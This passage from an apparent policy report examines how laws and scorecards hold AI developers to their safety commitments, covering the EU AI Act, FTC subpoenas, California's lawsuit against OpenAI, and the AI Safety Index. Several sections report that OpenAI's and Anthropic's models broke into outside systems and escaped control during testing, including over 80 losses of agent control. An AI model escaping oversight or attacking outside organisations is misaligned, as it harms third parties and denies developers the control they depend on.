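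### The EU AI Act and its code

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act, a company can't reduce its legal duties by promising less, whereas in California it can to some extent.

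Because the duties are broad, the EU published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. According to the European Commission, the Code spells out the duties in more detail and makes them easier for providers to meet. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models before putting it on the market.

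The list of signatories that the Commission first published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. An assessor should therefore treat a signature mainly as a company's choice of how to comply, rather than as a promise to do much more than the law requires.

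The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, restrict a model's sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

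How well the Commission can use these powers depends partly on its staff. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can formally alert the Office to a risk that affects the whole EU.

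### The planned EU investigations

The Commission's first test concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

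On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is too early to say that either company is under formal investigation or has broken the law.

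Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, because regulating them all would slow research and protect few people, but it is harder to justify once a model has attacked an outside organisation. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials, and neither company planned for its models to escape. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act will have a large gap, since a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

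### Deceptive claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their decisions, even if the company hasn't broken an AI law. This can include promises about safety. For example, a hospital might buy a product because the developer says it monitors its models constantly.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. The subpoenas don't mean the FTC has found a violation. If it does find deception, it usually issues an order rather than an immediate fine.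 But breaking the order can lead to large penalties, so an FTC case could make a voluntary commitment binding for years.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

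No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it takes such misbehaviour seriously and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. To prove deception, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. The nuisance claim is about danger to the public, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over different claims, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it to the public, including children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

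Private groups can also try suing under the same California unfair competition law. Four advocacy organisations, including Public Citizen, did so in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

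Deception law is weakest against companies that openly change their commitments. Google, for example, publicly replaced its weapons pledge. Critics could fairly accuse it of abandoning the pledge, but it would be hard to argue that Google was still misleading anyone about its policy.

### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI also made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervised its nonprofit and could have challenged its October 2025 restructuring. The promises protect the OpenAI Foundation's control and its safety committee's powers. They also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

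These conditions are firmer than a pledge on a website because OpenAI accepted them from officials with legal power over it. Outsiders still depend on those officials to act. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, published a letter in which a coalition asked Bonta to examine whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments and whether its governance protects it from conflicts of interest. The condition on directors' motives would be especially hard to check without board minutes, since directors who delay a safety measure to save money are unlikely to say so publicly.

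### A skipped test under each law

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every frontier model before release. In March 2028, the company releases a model without this test but writes in the system card that it followed its framework, and nobody is hurt.

| Law | Who could act | What they would have to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The framework required the test for this model, and the company didn't do it | Up to $1 million, and perhaps as much again for the false statement |
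| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The Attorney General, perhaps after an auditor finds the gap | Much the same | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company failed to assess or reduce a severe risk properly | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possibly limits on selling the model |
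| Deception law | The FTC or a state attorney general | The system card was likely to mislead people, and for the FTC, about something that mattered to customers | An order, and in some states a fine |

California's Attorney General would have the easiest case to prove, because the state wouldn't need to show harm or even that the test was useful. The company could defend the false statement as reasonable and made in good faith, for instance because a contractor had wrongly reported the test as complete, but that defence doesn't cover the failure to run the test. In Europe, the company might argue that it had assessed the risk just as well in another way.

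An outsider could compare the company's published commitments with its public report on the model. SB 53 requires that report to summarise how far outside evaluators took part, so an honest report would reveal any gap between the two. The outsider could then send the comparison to the Attorney General, but couldn't sue for the fine.

The framework's wording would matter most. If the company had written that it "may" use outside biologists, it would not have broken a commitment. A real dispute over wording began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had explained in the model's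 safety report that the safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances. An attorney general who took up the case would first have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct.

In September, the group made the simpler accusation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check this by looking for the documents, but they would usually need inside access to tell whether a safeguard was in place.

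### The incentive to promise less

When the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it, and lawyers who review the framework before publication will tend to notice this. For example, a developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, while one that promised only five and ran them all has complied.

SB 53 slightly limits the incentive, because a framework has to address all ten subjects and a company that materially weakens its framework must publish its reasons. But a company could address a subject in one vague sentence, and "we have revised our approach" might pass as a reason. Minimum standards, like those in the EU, are a better remedy because a company gains nothing by leaving them out of its framework.

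There is little direct evidence that companies have responded this way. xAI removed its thresholds the month before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic weakened its pause commitment the month after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with such a response, but Anthropic cited competitors as the reason for its change, and no public document links either decision to the law. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is slightly better evidence of a related problem, since OpenAI adopted the reading of its framework that required less of the company.

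Companies can also separate their binding promises from their more ambitious ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This may be better than cutting the voluntary policy down to what the company is willing to defend in court. Because of this separation, an assessor should check which document a company has designated as its legal framework before claiming that it broke the law by breaking a promise.

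### Public-good pledges

These laws mostly don't cover promises to do good with AI. Microsoft could close its AI for Good Lab without breaking SB 53 or the AI Act, and neither law requires a company to show that a project helped anyone. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but it is a state project to which companies have no duty to contribute.

Other laws cover a few cases. If a company signs a grant agreement with a charity, the charity may be able to sue for the money, so a charity that plans to rely on a pledge should get the amount, the dates and the consequences of non-payment in a signed contract. Charity law requires the OpenAI Foundation to use its assets for its charitable purposes, but doesn't set a deadline for the foundation's $25 billion commitment. A company that exaggerated a project's results to sell the product might also break laws against deception.

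## Using published scorecards without being misled by them

Checking a company's frameworks, contracts, evaluators and legal duties takes weeks, so many people rely on a published scorecard. A good one gathers evidence that a single reader would struggle to find. But its overall grade combines dozens of judgements, and readers need to know who made them and how. The two main scorecards for AI developers are the AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what companies disclose.

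### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July, and this was still the latest edition in early December. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, which are grouped into six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

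Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and each chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
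| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
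| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers thought even the top three had no explicit strategy for this. In risk assessment, human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do harm, but no company had run one on the flagship model under review. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

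The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the winter edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, so the Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem.

### Working out the overall score

The Institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore average:

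(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The Institute averages the exact domain scores, and it seems to round them down when it converts them to letters. If so, a domain score of 2.9 would appear as a B- (2.7). The Institute doesn't state its rounding rule, but each of the nine published scores is higher than the average of that company's letter grades, and xAI's overall 0.65 appears as an F although it is much closer to a D- (0.7).

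The Institute grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The table also shows OpenAI dropping from a C+ since the winter, but a score 0.02 higher would have kept it at a C+.

Averaging the domains gives each one a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an existential safety indicator counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information sharing one. Equal weighting is a choice, and readers may prefer other weights. The next table uses the letter grades to show how the results change if existential safety counts for nothing or double, or if current harms counts for nothing.

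| Company | Average of letters | Without existential safety | Existential safety doubled | Without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
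| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The top four stay in the same order throughout. Anthropic leads five domains and has the same letter as OpenAI in the sixth, so it would come first under almost any weighting. Its grade depends more on the weighting. Someone who leaves out plans for superhuman AI as too speculative to grade would give Anthropic a B- (2.80), while someone who counts them double would give it a low C+ (2.37).

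The lower rankings are fragile. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai in every column but behind it in the published order. Without current harms, xAI climbs from seventh to fifth, but even this may be due to rounding. Its published score of 0.65 implies about 3.9 points across the six domains. Its F in current harms could represent anything from 0 to just under 0.7 points, so its average for the other five is between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. These ranges overlap, so nobody can rank the three on this basis.

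### Who made the Index, and from what

The Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, so it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights. In the White House study, a zero could likewise reflect either poor practices or a lack of disclosure. The Institute's reviewers also differed in how they handled missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers.

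When reviewers choose the weights, they can also treat companies unevenly. Military use of AI is a new indicator in this edition, and several of the nine companies seek defence work. But the Institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, citing Claude's reported but unproven link to the school strike in Minab.

The Institute is also a campaigning organisation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the previous edition of the Index, quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". In February 2026 the Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It states openly in its two-page summary that the Index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

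A campaigner can still compile accurate evidence, but two of the ten information-sharing indicators favour companies that cooperate with the Institute. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Institute describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and doesn't mention who organised it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Institute did.

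The survey indicator is defensible because the answers revealed facts about outside testing and whistleblowing that companies hadn't published. But reviewers already saw those answers when they graded testing and governance, so a company can benefit from them twice. The indicator for signing a statement is harder to defend, since signing doesn't change how a company tests or protects its models.

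If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, the survey and statement indicators would make up a fifth of that domain, or a thirtieth of the total, and could move a company's overall score by at most about 0.14. That is too little to explain the order of the top four companies, whose scores are at least 0.27 apart. It could easily explain why Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, since Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

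The Institute has some good safeguards. It leaves the grading to outside volunteers, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They grade against fixed standards, so a company can't earn a high grade just by being better than the rest. The Institute also briefs them on Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies often follow government standards where American ones publish voluntary commitments. Most usefully, it publishes the evidence it gave them.

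But the Institute picks the reviewers, and some of them are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. The Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether every reviewer gave a C or the C is an average of an A and an F. SaferAI's scores also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the two results aren't fully independent because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks.

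### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It scores each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

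The researchers, from Stanford and other universities, contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, compared with 75.6% in the White House study. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

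IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. The average score was 41. The table ranks the eight companies that appear in both scorecards against each other.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.66) | 1st (46) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.28) | 3rd (35) |
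| Google | 3rd (2.01) | 2nd (41) |
| Meta | 4th (1.32) | 5th (31) |
| Alibaba | 5th (0.87) | 6th (26) |
| xAI | 6th (0.65) | 8th (14) |
| DeepSeek | 7th (0.47) | 4th (32) |
| Mistral | 8th (0.33) | 7th (18) |

DeepSeek's position differs most between the two indexes. Anyone can download its model, and the company disclosed most of the basic facts about the model and nearly half of what Stanford asked about computing. These disclosures count for little in the AI Safety Index, where DeepSeek, which has no published safety framework, got four Fs. It also scored zero for monitoring after release in Stanford's index. Both results are reasonable, because a company can explain in detail how it built a model and still have no plan for controlling the model's risks.

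Google and OpenAI swap places for a similar reason. Google disclosed more about how it acquires data (33% of the points against OpenAI's 8%) and who gets access to its model (50% against 0%). OpenAI disclosed more about risks (60% against 20%), safeguards built into the model (80% against 40%) and monitoring after release (71% against 43%). So the two scorecards agree on the subjects closest to safety, though each percentage comes from only a few questions. On risks, for example, OpenAI scored three points and Google scored one.

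Wan and colleagues disclose that Klyman, one of the lead researchers, started a job at Google in October 2025. They say that all the scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's work.

### Do ratings change what companies do?

Stanford's index has changed what companies disclose. Between its first two editions, in October 2023 and May 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of this information appeared in reports companies wrote for the index, so they probably wouldn't have published it otherwise. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing these reports.

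A similar effect appeared in what companies disclosed about the security of model weights. The White House study found nothing public on this subject from 11 of 16 companies. In the 2025 edition of the index, eight of 13 disclosed how they prevent theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures, although the two studies covered different companies and asked different questions.

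After earlier progress, the average score fell from 58 to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calls this a deterioration in transparency, but part of the fall comes from a harder test, because the 2025 edition introduced 55 new questions, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Other evidence of a decline doesn't depend on the questions. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its model's training computation and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024. The paper also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

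There is much less evidence that ratings change safety practice itself. Meta rose two places in the AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the Institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta might have expanded its own without any rating.

Anthropic's case suggests that a ranking puts little pressure on the leader. The company came first in the winter edition in December 2025, weakened its pause commitment in February and came first again in the summer, although reviewers criticised the change and the Institute recommended reversing it. A company only has to do better than the others to come first, and Anthropic's competitors had weakened their own commitments too.

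Wan and colleagues propose a related explanation for their own results. All five Frontier Model Forum members they scored finished in the middle, perhaps because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, ratings may do more to improve the worst companies than the best. However, xAI has come near the bottom of both scorecards and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the latest AI Safety Index survey.

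Researchers could test the effect of ratings more convincingly by comparing companies added to a scorecard early with similar companies added later. But with so few leading developers, and new laws affecting all of them at once, the answer would probably still be uncertain.

### What neither scorecard measures

Neither scorecard shows whether a public-good lab helps anyone. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for such work. Stanford's index has one indicator on benefits, which gives a company a point for disclosing an assessment of its model's benefits, whatever the assessment found. Neither index scores Microsoft, so a charity deciding whether to work with Microsoft's lab would learn nothing from them.

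### How to use a scorecard

The details behind a scorecard are usually more useful than the ranking. Four steps help a reader get to them.

1. **Read the indicator.** Names can mislead. On 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index of its own. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, it measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on it and have no whistleblowing policy or safety framework at all.

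2. **Open the evidence.** The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets show that Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and still had none by June 2026. That is a specific broken promise, and it is more useful to a regulator or customer than Mistral's F. The sheets also show that OpenAI, which got a B- for information sharing, told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California law already required it to report some of them.

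3. **Check the date.** The AI Safety Index stops at 3 June 2026. It therefore misses the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the new arrangements for evaluators to work inside the company. Stanford's latest scores are older still, because they concern the models that were each company's flagship in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. A reader should look for newer evidence on any point that matters to the decision.

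4. **Ignore small differences.** Suppose four reviewers graded a domain (the Institute doesn't publish the number). If one of them raised a company's grade by a single step, its overall score would rise by about 0.01 (0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), which is the whole gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In Stanford's index, the two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 of the 100 questions per company, so DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta means nothing. IBM's 81-point lead over xAI clearly reflects a real difference in what they disclose.
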